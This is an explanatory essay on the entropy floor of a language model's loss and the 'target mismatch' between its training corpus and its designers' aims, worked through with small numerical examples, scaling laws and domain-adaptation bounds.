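# Random variation and target mismatch in a language model's remaining loss

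## How a language model's loss is computed and what its floor is

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, the corpus, by adjusting its parameters (often many billions of numbers) so that the words which actually follow get higher probabilities. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It falls as developers add parameters and text, but never to zero, because nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will put next. A better model or more data would remove some of the remaining loss, and the rest comes from the text itself. The corpus also contains mistakes, prejudices and rubbish, and a model that predicts the corpus well predicts those well too.

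### From a sentence to a number

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates a model's output with the opening "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The probabilities must add up to one, so a model can raise one word's probability only by lowering others. To write text, the software draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process on the longer text. Because the model writes using the same probabilities it predicts with, a model that has learned to match its corpus in prediction will also write text like that corpus.

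The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave probability one adds nothing, and a token that it thought nearly impossible adds a lot. A chapter of the same textbook on much simpler models, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), has real numbers to try this on. They come from the questions that people put to an old dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The model looks only at the preceding word and gets its probabilities by counting. For "I want English food" it gives:

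| Token | Probability | Minus natural log |
|---|---|---|
| I (as first word) | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| English | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The last column adds up to 10.39, and dividing by five tokens gives a loss of 2.08 nats per token, where nats are the unit for natural logarithms. In bits, which use logarithms to base 2, the loss is 3.0, the same as for a model guessing among eight equally likely words each time. About two thirds of the total comes from the word "English", because hardly anyone in Berkeley was asking for English food.

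Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Comparisons between models therefore often use bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes. For the restaurant sentence, this is 15 bits divided by 19 bytes, or about 0.79 bits per byte.

A model's loss is meaningful only on text it was not trained on. A model that had memorised a sentence could give each of its words a probability close to one and have a loss of almost zero, which is why Jurafsky and Martin insist on a test set that shares nothing with the training set. Arora and Goyal note that with very large corpora, where training passes over each text only once or a few times, the loss on held-out text ends up almost the same as the loss on the training text.

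### Entropy, cross-entropy and the floor

A coin is the easiest place to see why the loss has a lower limit. Suppose that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and that a model has the odds exactly right. Each head costs it −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, and each tail −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The average is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, about 0.50 nats per toss. This is the entropy of the coin: the average loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. With p(x) for the true probability of an outcome x, the formula is

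H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

A model usually assigns different probabilities, q. The outcomes still occur with frequencies p, but the model's loss on outcome x is −ln q(x), so its average loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) ln q(x). Here are the average losses four models would have on the same coin, in nats per toss.

| Model's probability of heads | Loss | Entropy of the coin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
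| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The model in the bottom row is right about which side is more likely, but it does worse than a model that treats the coin as fair, because its loss on each tail is so large.

The difference in the last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of q from p:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) ).

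The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and its value depends on their order. It is 0.19 nats from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time to a model of a fair coin, and 0.22 nats in the other direction.

That the loss splits this way is a matter of one line of algebra. For every outcome, −ln q(x) equals −ln p(x) plus ln( p(x)/q(x) ). Weight each side by p(x), add up over the outcomes, and the result is

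loss = H(p) + KL(p||q).

The KL term cannot be negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t is 1. Substituting q(x)/p(x) for t and averaging over p gives −KL(p||q) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), where both sums run over the outcomes that can occur. The first sum is at most one and the second is exactly one, so −KL(p||q) is at most zero. It equals zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every outcome, so the lowest possible loss is H(p), and only a model whose probabilities match the true ones reaches it.

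Text is like a long series of different coins, each with tens of thousands of sides, because the odds on the next token depend on all the text before it. The corpus distribution, p, gives the probabilities of each possible continuation of a preceding text, for text of the kind used in training. Averaging the identity over all preceding texts, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the same two terms for a language model. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) contains a full proof. The entropy term is the floor, the lowest average loss that any model can reach on fresh text from the corpus distribution. The KL term is the reducible gap. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call the two terms "irreducible loss" and "reducible loss", and Arora and Goyal call the gap "excess entropy". Jeon and Van Roy (2024),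 in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that even an omniscient predictor has a loss above zero when the data are random.

H(p) does not depend on the model's parameters, so training can change only the gap. Any change that lowers the expected loss therefore moves the model closer to the corpus distribution, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) states explicitly. By a standard inequality that the paper also uses, the probabilities that the model and the corpus give to any set of continuations can differ by at most the square root of half the gap. If the gap at some point in a text is 0.02 nats, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model close to the floor must therefore closely match its corpus, at least on the kinds of text that the corpus contains. Preceding texts that never occur in the corpus have no weight in the average, so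 the identity does not constrain what the model does with them.

### Why one cannot simply read off the floor

The identity is exact, but evaluating a language model gives only the left-hand side. We could estimate the coin's probabilities by tossing it ten thousand times and counting the results, but counting fails for text once sequences are more than a few words long. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" and note that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for sequences of that length. Most long passages occur only once, so there is no record of the other continuations that might have followed.

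Arora and Goyal illustrate this with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader is certain that "they" refers to the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and all of that loss is gap. A perfect model of a fair coin has the same loss, but all of it is floor. The loss alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, and Arora and Goyal conclude that finding out how much of a loss is entropy requires asking humans.

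Comparing models can lower the upper limit on the floor, but it cannot show how far below the best model's loss the floor lies. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) report in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that their model Chinchilla had a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on program code and 1.026 on chat logs from Ubuntu support channels. Perhaps chat is that much less predictable than code, or perhaps Chinchilla had learned it less well. The paper also lists a loss of 0.857 on the chat logs for a rival model, Jurassic-1. If both scores refer to the same text and Jurassic-1 had not trained on it, the floor for the chat logs is at most 0.857, and Chinchilla's loss was at least 0.169 above the floor.

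The floor is the part of the loss due to aleatoric uncertainty, the unpredictability that remains for a predictor that knows the distribution perfectly and sees only the given context. The gap is the part due to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the predictor has not learned and which more data or a better model could remove. Someone who has just picked up a strange coin has both kinds of uncertainty about the next toss. After a thousand tosses, almost all the epistemic uncertainty is gone, but the aleatoric uncertainty is unchanged. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that what counts as aleatoric depends on the analysis one adopts.

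### Scaling laws

A more ambitious way to get at the floor is to train many models of different sizes, watch how the loss falls, and extend the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and described the losses with a formula that has since become standard:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants. Researchers choose them so that the formula, called a scaling law, matches the losses of the models they have trained.

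The formula's terms come from comparing predictors. An ideal predictor, which uses the corpus distribution itself, has loss E, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues say that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The best possible transformer (the network design of nearly all large language models) with only N parameters does somewhat worse, and A/N^α is the extra loss from its limited size. Training doesn't reach that best transformer in practice, because it takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample, and B/D^β represents the loss this adds. Doubling the number of parameters divides A/N^α by 2^α and leaves E unchanged. So E corresponds to the floor, and the two fractions together correspond to the reducible gap.

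This reading assumes, as Henighan and colleagues state, that a transformer with unlimited data and unlimited size could match the data distribution exactly. If it could not, E would be above the true floor because it would include some error that a different design might remove. The formula also has a weak theoretical basis. Jeon and Van Roy describe the derivation by Hoffmann and colleagues as informal and somewhat speculative. Their own version is more rigorous, but it covers data from an artificial two-layer network, which is very different from English prose. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a law in which the loss above the floor depends on whichever of the two fractions is larger, with their sum as a special case.

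*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the standard formula, fitted to small training runs, predicts the losses of larger ones. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the difference in computing power between the small and large runs grew. Since E is the formula's prediction for an infinitely large run, this is a reason to doubt its exact value. Textbook accounts have not changed much in response, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents E as the entropy of natural text. It is safer to call the fitted constant the fitted asymptote and to treat it as an estimate of the floor that may be off.

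### The corpus and what designers want

The loss measures how well a model predicts its corpus, but the people who build the model generally want something else from it. Suppose that, on the web, "A goldfish can remember things for" is followed by "three seconds", a popular myth, 70% of the time and by "months", which is much closer to the truth, 30% of the time. A model at the floor gives "three seconds" a probability of 0.7 and repeats the myth in 70% of the text it generates from those words, although its designers would want "months" nearly every time.

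The intended distribution, g, gives the probabilities with which designers would want the model to continue, given the same preceding text. The target mismatch is the distance between g and the corpus distribution, p. The two can differ on more than truth. For example, a model that sees many sentences like "The professor said that he", which Jurafsky and Martin mention, may come to associate professors only with male pronouns, and a designer may not want that whatever the corpus contains. Nobody has written g down in full, and designers of different products would write different versions, but it is still a useful idealisation, much as p is.

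The goldfish example also shows how easily the two problems can be confused. A seven-to-three split has an entropy of 0.61 nats, which is added to the floor at this point in the text. The amount is the same whether the split is a dispute in which most of the web is wrong, as it is here, or harmless variation between two equally good ways of ending a sentence.

A developer has a large, well-trained model whose loss has almost stopped falling, but some of its outputs are bad. These may be errors that further training would fix, or the model may be accurately reproducing what its corpus contains. The question is what evidence could distinguish random variation in the text, which no model can predict, from a mismatch between the text and the designers' aim, and whether the loss can be part of that evidence.

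## What the loss leaves out when the corpus is not what designers want

If training goes as well as possible, the model's probabilities q equal the corpus distribution p. The reducible gap is then zero, and the loss is at its floor. The model's distance from g, the distribution its designers want, is KL(g||p). This distance depends only on the corpus and the designers' aim, so a larger model or a longer run on the same kind of text would not change it.

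Now take a model that somehow does exactly what the designers want, so that q = g. Putting g in place of q in the identity for the loss gives this model's loss on the corpus:

H(p) + KL(p||g).

A model that writes exactly as its designers want has a higher loss on held-out text from the corpus than a model that imitates the corpus perfectly, unless the designers want text just like the corpus. A developer who chose between the two models by this loss would keep the imitator and discard the model that the designers wanted.

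KL(g||p), the target mismatch, is the extra loss that the imitator would have on text written as the designers want it, compared with a model that matched g. KL(p||g) is the extra loss that the intended model has on the corpus. The loss that developers minimise, H(p) + KL(p||q), does not contain g.

### Three examples with two possible words

Suppose that in the corpus, "She sat down on the" continues with "sofa" 70% of the time and "couch" 30% of the time, and that the designers are happy with this. "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%, but the designers want "Canberra" 99% of the time, leaving 1% for cases such as a character in a novel who gets it wrong. "The bull charges at the red cape because of its" continues with "colour" 99% of the time, but the designers want "movement" 99% of the time, because the movement provokes the bull. The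 percentages are invented, and for simplicity each prompt has only two possible continuations. All loss values are in nats.

| Example | Corpus | Designers' aim | Floor | Target mismatch | Loss of the intended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa / couch | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| Canberra / Sydney | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.611 | 0.309 | 1.389 |
| movement / colour | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.056 | 4.50 | 4.56 |

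The mismatch for Canberra, for example, is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.7) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.3), which is 0.343 − 0.034.

As in the goldfish example, a perfect imitator has the same loss whether the variation is harmless, as with the sofa, or a mistake, as with Canberra. The bull example is worse because it has by far the lowest loss of the three and by far the largest mismatch. A corpus in which the same mistake nearly always appears is very easy to predict, so someone who looked for faults where a good model's loss is high would check the bull example last.

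Training would also undo the designers' work if it started from the intended model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why with a calculation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They multiply the probabilities that a model gives to some set of outputs by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the probability the model gives to the set minus the set's frequency in the corpus. For the intended model and "Canberra", this is 0.99 − 0.7, or 0.29. Because the slope is positive, lowering the probability a little lowers the loss, and training can keep lowering the probability until it reaches 0.7.

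Kalai and colleagues use the calculation to argue that a model can make mistakes even when its corpus has none. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, are too rare to learn, and a model whose probabilities match frequencies in this way will sometimes state them wrongly. If a model never states them wrongly, its probabilities must differ from the corpus frequencies, and cross-entropy training tends to remove such differences.

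### The distance from the aim during training

The target mismatch is constant, but a model's distance from the aim, KL(g||q), changes throughout training. Suppose a model starts by giving each of the two words a probability of one half.

| Example | Probability of the right word | Loss on the corpus | Distance from the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.459 |
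| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.309 |
| movement | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| movement | 0.3 | 0.365 | 1.139 |
| movement | 0.1 | 0.127 | 2.225 |
| movement | 0.01 | 0.056 | 4.503 |

The loss falls in both examples. In one, the model gets closer to what the designers want, and in the other it gets further away with every step. A little algebra shows how this can happen:

KL(g||q) = KL(g||p) + Σ g(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) ).

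The reducible gap, Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) ), has the same logarithms as the equation above, but it weights them by how often each word appears in the corpus instead of how often the designers want it. Unlike the gap, the sum weighted by g can be negative. For the bull, that sum starts at −3.87 nats, so the untrained model is 3.87 nats closer to the designers' aim than the fully trained one.

The effect of training on this corpus also depends on the model's starting point. If earlier training on cleaner text had raised the probability of "Canberra" to 0.9, the model would be only 0.071 nats from the aim. Training on this corpus would then lower its loss from 0.765 to 0.611 nats but increase its distance from the aim to 0.309 nats.

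The early part of training looks much better in real models, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens is 10.8 nats from the designers' aim in the bull example. If the model learns that only "movement" and "colour" make sense here before it learns which is more common, its distance from the aim falls to 0.64 nats and then climbs to 4.50. Most of what a model learns from a corpus, such as spelling, grammar and most facts, is presumably also what designers want, so a falling loss usually does go with a better model. But this depends on p and g agreeing, so a falling loss is not a reason for confidence where they disagree.

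### A corpus with wanted and unwanted documents

Faults often come in whole documents, for example spam pages or propaganda. Suppose that a share e of the documents in a corpus comes from an unwanted source with distribution b, and that the rest is exactly what the designers want. Then

p = (1 − e) g + e b,

where the three distributions now give the probabilities of whole documents.

The floor of this corpus follows from counting the same uncertainty in two ways. Think of each document as the result of a weighted coin toss that picks the source, followed by a draw from that source. The total entropy of source and text together is the entropy of the toss plus the average entropy of the text once the source is known. It is also the entropy of the text plus whatever uncertainty about the source remains after reading it. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

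H(p) = (1 − e) H(g) + e H(b) + I(source; text).

The last term is the mutual information between a document and its source, which is the average number of nats by which reading the document reduces uncertainty about the source. It is zero if the two sources produce the same distribution of documents. It can't exceed the entropy of the toss, which is 0.611 nats for e = 0.3.

The floor includes all three terms, so little can be inferred from it about e. Suppose that documents are 1,000 tokens long, that wanted text has an entropy of 2 nats per token, and that the sources are easy to tell apart. If the unwanted documents are equally unpredictable, making them 30% of the corpus raises the floor from 2,000 nats per document to 2,000.6. If they are formulaic, with 1 nat per token, the floor falls to 1,700.6, and if they are erratic, with 3 nats per token, it rises to 2,300.6. A developer who sees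 a floor of 1.7 nats per token cannot tell whether the corpus contains a lot of spam or a lot of predictable good writing.

The target mismatch has an upper limit here. Every document's probability under p is at least (1 − e) times its probability under g, because the unwanted source can only add to it. So ln( g(x)/p(x) ) is at most −ln(1 − e) for every document, and averaging over g gives

KL(g||p) ≤ −ln(1 − e).

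With e = 0.3, the limit is 0.357 nats per document. The document's total entropy is around 2,000 nats, so the mismatch is less than 0.02% of it. Yet 30% of the documents that a perfect imitator writes from scratch are unwanted.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, apply the same inequality to models of images. They mix an excellent model with one that produces white noise, so that 99% of the generated images are noise. The mixture gives each image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its loss is higher by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image. The losses of different models on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands of nats, so hardly anyone would notice the increase. Conversely, a model that stores its training images and returns them with imperceptible noise produces very convincing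 pictures but has a very high loss on new ones. Theis and colleagues conclude that researchers have to evaluate a model directly on its intended application.

The divergence in the other direction can be very large. Suppose the intended model, which expects wanted text, has a loss of 4 nats per token on the unwanted documents, where a model of those documents would have 2. Its average loss on the whole corpus is then 2,600 nats per document, about 600 more than the perfect imitator's, whereas the imitator's loss on wanted text is at most 0.357 nats per document more than the intended model's. If the intended model gives any document in the corpus a probability of zero, its loss is infinite. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) caps the loss partly for this reason, so that a model may give an outlier or an error zero probability if this makes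 the rest of the data much more likely.

Mistakes scattered through otherwise good documents add up differently. Suppose a document contains ten separate facts, each wrong 30% of the time, and the designers want all of them right. The mismatch is −ln 0.7 for each fact, or 3.57 nats in total, and only 2.8% of documents have no mistake. The limit for documents also gives 3.57 nats if any document with a mistake counts as unwanted, since e is then 0.972. So the same error rate can leave most documents perfect or almost none, depending on how the errors cluster.

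The size of the mismatch also doesn't show what is wrong. Suppose that designers want two equally good endings half the time each, and the corpus has them 86% and 14% of the time. The mismatch is 0.365 nats, slightly more than the upper limit for a corpus in which 30% of documents are spam. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) criticizes divergences in general for reducing different kinds of failure to a single number. Experiments on image classifiers support this criticism. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the data in controlled ways and computed each change's KL divergence exactly. Changing the class proportions barely affected accuracy at divergences where adding noise to the images ruined it. Image classifiers are very different from language models, but the arithmetic above gives a reason to expect something similar for text.

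### Where target mismatch fits in learning theory

Learning theory usually divides a model's error above the best possible into parts. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, a 2021 survey, has three. Approximation error is how much worse the best model of the chosen kind is than an ideal predictor. Generalisation error, also called estimation error, comes from learning from a finite sample, and optimisation error comes from not finding the best fit to that sample. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their scaling law from a similar division, in which the text's distribution defines both the ideal predictor and the error of every other predictor. Khorasani and colleagues built an artificial world of images in which they could compute the floor and the gap exactly, and both are again relative to the data's own distribution.

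To include the designers' aim, measure the model on text that follows g. Its loss there is

H(g) + KL(g||p) + Σ g(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) ).

H(g) is the random variation that designers accept, and KL(g||p) is the target mismatch. The remaining sum, weighted by g, contains the error left by approximation, estimation and optimisation. More parameters and more data can bring this sum to zero, but they don't change KL(g||p). If the sum was negative, as in the bull example, bringing it to zero increases the total loss.

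The closest established theory is domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from one group of email users and then has to work for someone new. A domain in their theory has two parts: how often each input occurs, and a labelling function that gives the probability of a positive label for each input. Their first theorem, for classifiers that answer yes or no, is

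target error ≤ source error + difference in inputs + difference in labels.

The difference in inputs is twice the largest gap between the probabilities of any set of inputs under the two domains. The difference in labels is the average gap between the two labelling functions, computed on the inputs of whichever domain gives the smaller average.

The corpus can be treated as the source and the designers' aim as the target. Each of the three examples has only one preceding text, so the inputs do not differ. Suppose a classifier always picks the more common word.

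| Example | Source error | Difference in labels | Upper limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| movement | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For the bull, the theorem is exact because the classifier has almost no error on the corpus, and the whole difference in labels carries over to the target. For Canberra, the limit is much too pessimistic, because a classifier that always answers "Canberra" corrects the mistake in a minority of the corpus's answers. Software that always takes a language model's most probable word would also answer "Canberra", whereas drawing words at random from the model's probabilities gives "Sydney" 30% of the time. But that software would also never write "couch", and it would be wrong about the bull every time instead of 99% of the time.

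Ben-David and colleagues also give a version of their bound that replaces the difference in labels with λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier can have on both domains. If λ is large, they write, no classifier does well on both, so one cannot expect to find a good one for the target by training only on the source. λ is 1.00 for the bull, which is the worst case, and 0.31 for Canberra. But it is 0.60 for the sofa, even though the corpus and the aim agree perfectly, because a classifier must choose one word and the harmless variation then counts as error in both domains. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) criticises this weakness, calling these bounds practical only if the labelling is deterministic in both domains. Text rarely meets that condition, so for language models the theory is better for identifying what matters than for measuring it.

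The difference in labels is harder to estimate than the difference in inputs. A developer can estimate a version of the difference in inputs without any labels, by training a classifier to tell the two domains' inputs apart and measuring how well it does. Estimating the difference in labels requires someone to say what the right answers are in the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues expected this difference to be small in practice, which seems fair for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is. But one cannot assume it is small for a corpus with mistakes in it.

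The corpus cannot supply the missing information, because the sofa and Canberra examples have identical frequencies and a learning method that sees only frequencies must produce the same model for both. If that model gives the more common word a probability of 0.7, it is exactly right for the sofa and 0.309 nats off for Canberra. A probability of about 0.87 minimizes the larger of the two errors, leaving the model off by 0.10 nats in each example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents an impossibility result of this kind alongside the adaptation bounds: if two target problems produce the same source data, no method that learns only from the source can guarantee a low error on both.

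### Designers who only know what they do not want

g may require more precision than designers can give. Nobody could say whether "sofa" should have a probability of 0.7 or 0.6, and hardly anybody would care, but many people could say that "Sydney" is wrong.

The argument also works with this weaker kind of aim. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and define a model's error rate as the total probability it gives to the errors. A model at the floor gives the errors the same probability as the corpus does. If only "Sydney" and "colour" count as errors, the rate is 0 for the sofa, 0.3 for Canberra and 0.99 for the bull. The rate is at most 0.3 for the corpus with 30% spam, and exactly 0.3 if every spam document counts as an error and no wanted one does. Again the sofa and Canberra have the same loss but different error rates.

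When a model's loss is above the floor, the square-root inequality limits how far the model's error rate can be from the corpus's. If the gap is 0.02 nats on a short answer and the corpus is wrong 30% of the time, the model is wrong between 20% and 40% of the time. For long documents the inequality gives no useful limit, because even a small gap per token adds up to several nats.

Kalai and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the corpus contains no errors and shows that a trained model will still make some. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that matched such a corpus perfectly would make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data, so all the errors here come from the gap between the model and the corpus. Kalai and colleagues mention separately that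 models may copy factual errors from their corpora, which they consider too obvious to need a formal treatment. A real model makes errors for both reasons, and distinguishing them requires counting the errors in the corpus as well as measuring the model's error rate.

Hanneke and colleagues turn the weaker aim into the training problem of finding the model with the lowest loss among those that never produce anything invalid. One of their examples is a simple model of mathematical formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which every opening brace needs a closing one. A model that looks only at the last few characters can follow this rule by never leaving a brace open for long. It then gives real formulas a lower probability than it otherwise could, but is still preferable for some purposes. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) continues this work and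 also sets separate tolerances for loss and for invalid output.

In these examples, the data are valid, and the model produces invalid output because it is too simple to match them. Hanneke and colleagues note that their results extend to data with invalid examples if one removes those examples, which in effect gives the model a different corpus. Their method also uses information from outside the data, because the learner can submit any text to an oracle, such as a LaTeX compiler, that checks whether it is invalid. One of their proofs uses a case in which samples of the data give no information about the boundary between valid and invalid text, so a learner has to find it by querying the oracle. If the learner must also choose its model from a fixed family, the number of queries it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

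*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that choosing the model with the highest likelihood can fail to produce one that answers correctly, even when every demonstration is correct. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) give a small example in *Entropy Regularization*. Every question has two correct answers and a wrong one, and the demonstrator picks either correct answer with probability 1/2. One candidate model does the same. Each of the others favours one correct answer per question, giving it probability 5/8, the other correct answer 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4. If no question occurs twice in the training data, one of these others favours every answer that the demonstrator gave. Its training loss is 0.47 nats, against 0.69 for the model that is never wrong, so training selects a model that answers wrongly a quarter of the time.

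Unlike the Canberra failure, this is an estimation error, and a test on new questions would reveal it. On those questions, the selected model's most probable answers match the demonstrator's only half the time, and its loss rises to 1.27 nats while the other model's stays at 0.69. In the Canberra example, held-out text contains "Sydney" just as often as the training text does, so testing on a new sample would not reveal the problem.

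Designers also cannot express everything they want as a list of unacceptable outputs. No designer would forbid the sentence "The professor said that he was late", but a designer may well object if nearly every professor in a model's output is a man. The fault is in the frequencies, and describing it requires at least a rough idea of g.

### Prompts that select a better part of the corpus

Another objection is that people usually give a language model a prompt, and the prompt may select a context in which the corpus is close to what designers want. If the prompt is two paragraphs of a careful encyclopaedia article, the model will probably continue with similar text, however much spam the corpus contains.

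Theis and colleagues make this point about their mixture of an excellent image model with white noise. Although 99% of the mixture's images are noise, it fills in the missing part of a photograph almost as well as the excellent model does. The visible part is so much more probable under the excellent model than under the noise that practically all of the mixture's weight shifts to the excellent model.

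The same calculation works for documents. In a corpus with a share e of unwanted documents, the odds that a document is a wanted one are (1 − e)/e before any of it is known. After a model at the floor has read a prompt c, the odds are

((1 − e)/e) × ( g(c)/b(c) ).

If 30% of the corpus is unwanted (e = 0.3), the chance of an unwanted continuation falls to 1% once the prompt is 42 times as likely to open a wanted document as an unwanted one. Twenty tokens that are each 21% more probable in wanted documents are enough to reach that ratio. If 99% of the corpus is unwanted, the ratio has to be about 9,800, which is harder to reach but possible with a long prompt.

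The objection is largely right about corpora in which good and bad text come in different kinds of document, and developers can help by marking documents for quality before training. It is much weaker where the good documents contain the mistake too. If careful encyclopaedias also write that bulls charge because of the colour red, a prompt in that style leads to the same mistake. Prompting can only select something that the corpus contains in a recognisable context. If one article in a hundred comes from a specialist who has it right, a prompt that sounds like that specialist may work.

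The formula also applies to bad prompts. If a prompt is 42 times as likely to open an unwanted document as a wanted one, the chance of an unwanted continuation rises from 30% to 95%. A user who writes carelessly, or who repeats a conspiracy theory and asks for more detail, may write such a prompt unintentionally. If 90% of users write prompts that lower the chance to 1% and the other 10% write prompts that raise it to 95%, about 10% of the output across all users is unwanted.

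Kalai and colleagues allow for this by adding a separate distribution of prompts to their theory. The mismatch that matters to a company is then the average of KL(g||p) over its customers' prompts, so two companies can have quite different values for the same model. A developer can learn little from even a very low loss about how the model will answer prompts unlike anything in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which they think may be unlikely in training text and may lead some models to a wrong answer.

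## Which variation in text counts as random

Whether variation in a text counts as random depends on what the predictor knows, and in practice also on what it can compute and which outcomes one treats as different. For example, the digits of a telephone number are random only to a reader who has nothing but the page. The person typing the number already knows them, and anyone with the right directory can look them up. People sometimes describe the loss floor as the part of a text that is inherently random, but that description leaves out this dependence on the predictor.

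### What the predictor is given

Suppose a customer writes to a company to ask for an employee's telephone number. The reply consists of seven digits and a closing phrase, either "Regards" or "Best wishes". If all numbers and both phrases are equally likely, the entropy of the reply is 7 × ln 10 + ln 2, or 16.81 nats. The customer's letter mentions the town, which determines the first three digits, and a directory would determine the other four.

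| What settles it | Part of the reply | Nats | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's letter | first three digits | 6.91 | 0.41 |
| A directory | last four digits | 9.21 | 0.55 |
| The employee's taste | closing phrase | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Majumdar has a general version of this table. If X is the prompt and Y the target output, the "reliability ceiling" is

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y),

the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes. It is 0.41 here. Majumdar calls it a ceiling because a model that sees only X cannot produce anything that carries more information about Y than X itself does. The remainder, 1 − R*, is H(Y|X)/H(Y), the entropy that is left once the prompt is known, as a share of the total. Majumdar divides it in two:

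1 − R* = I(C_r; Y | X)/H(Y) + I(C_u; Y | X, C_r)/H(Y).

C_r is context that somebody could supply, such as the directory, and C_u is subjective context that nobody could supply. In the example, the two terms are 0.55 and 0.04. They add up to the whole remainder only if X, C_r and C_u together fully determine the output. If the employee might mistype, neither term includes that uncertainty.

The floor of a corpus, averaged over all its tasks, splits in the same way. Extra context can lower the first part, which is why it helps to let a model look things up before it answers, but Majumdar proves that the gain cannot exceed that part. The floor therefore depends on how much context the model has. The restaurant model that saw only the preceding word had a higher floor than a model that sees the whole conversation, because extra information cannot raise the average entropy.

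The two parts are less distinct than the formula suggests. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as context that somebody could supply, but counts aesthetic judgments as subjective because they have no fixed value. Yet the employee's last ten letters would probably show which closing phrase she uses, so some of what looks like taste is also missing information. The formula also requires C_u to help determine the output, which it could not do in a case where it had no value.

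Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly, and offers benchmark scores as indirect evidence. On most writing benchmarks, the best models score similarly, well below the maximum, whereas on mathematics benchmarks where the best models score similarly, their scores are nearly perfect. A lower ceiling for writing could explain this difference, but so could a weakness shared by models with similar training.

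### What the predictor can compute

A model may be unable to predict text even when the preceding text fully determines it. For example, some web pages show a file followed by its hash, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. The hash has zero entropy given the file, but a model that cannot do the calculation cannot reliably predict it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues build a theory around such cases in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Their main example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. No program that runs in a feasible time can tell the string from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it. If the seed has 128 bits and the string has a million, the string's entropy in the usual sense is at most 128 bits, but for a predictor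 with limited time it is close to a million.

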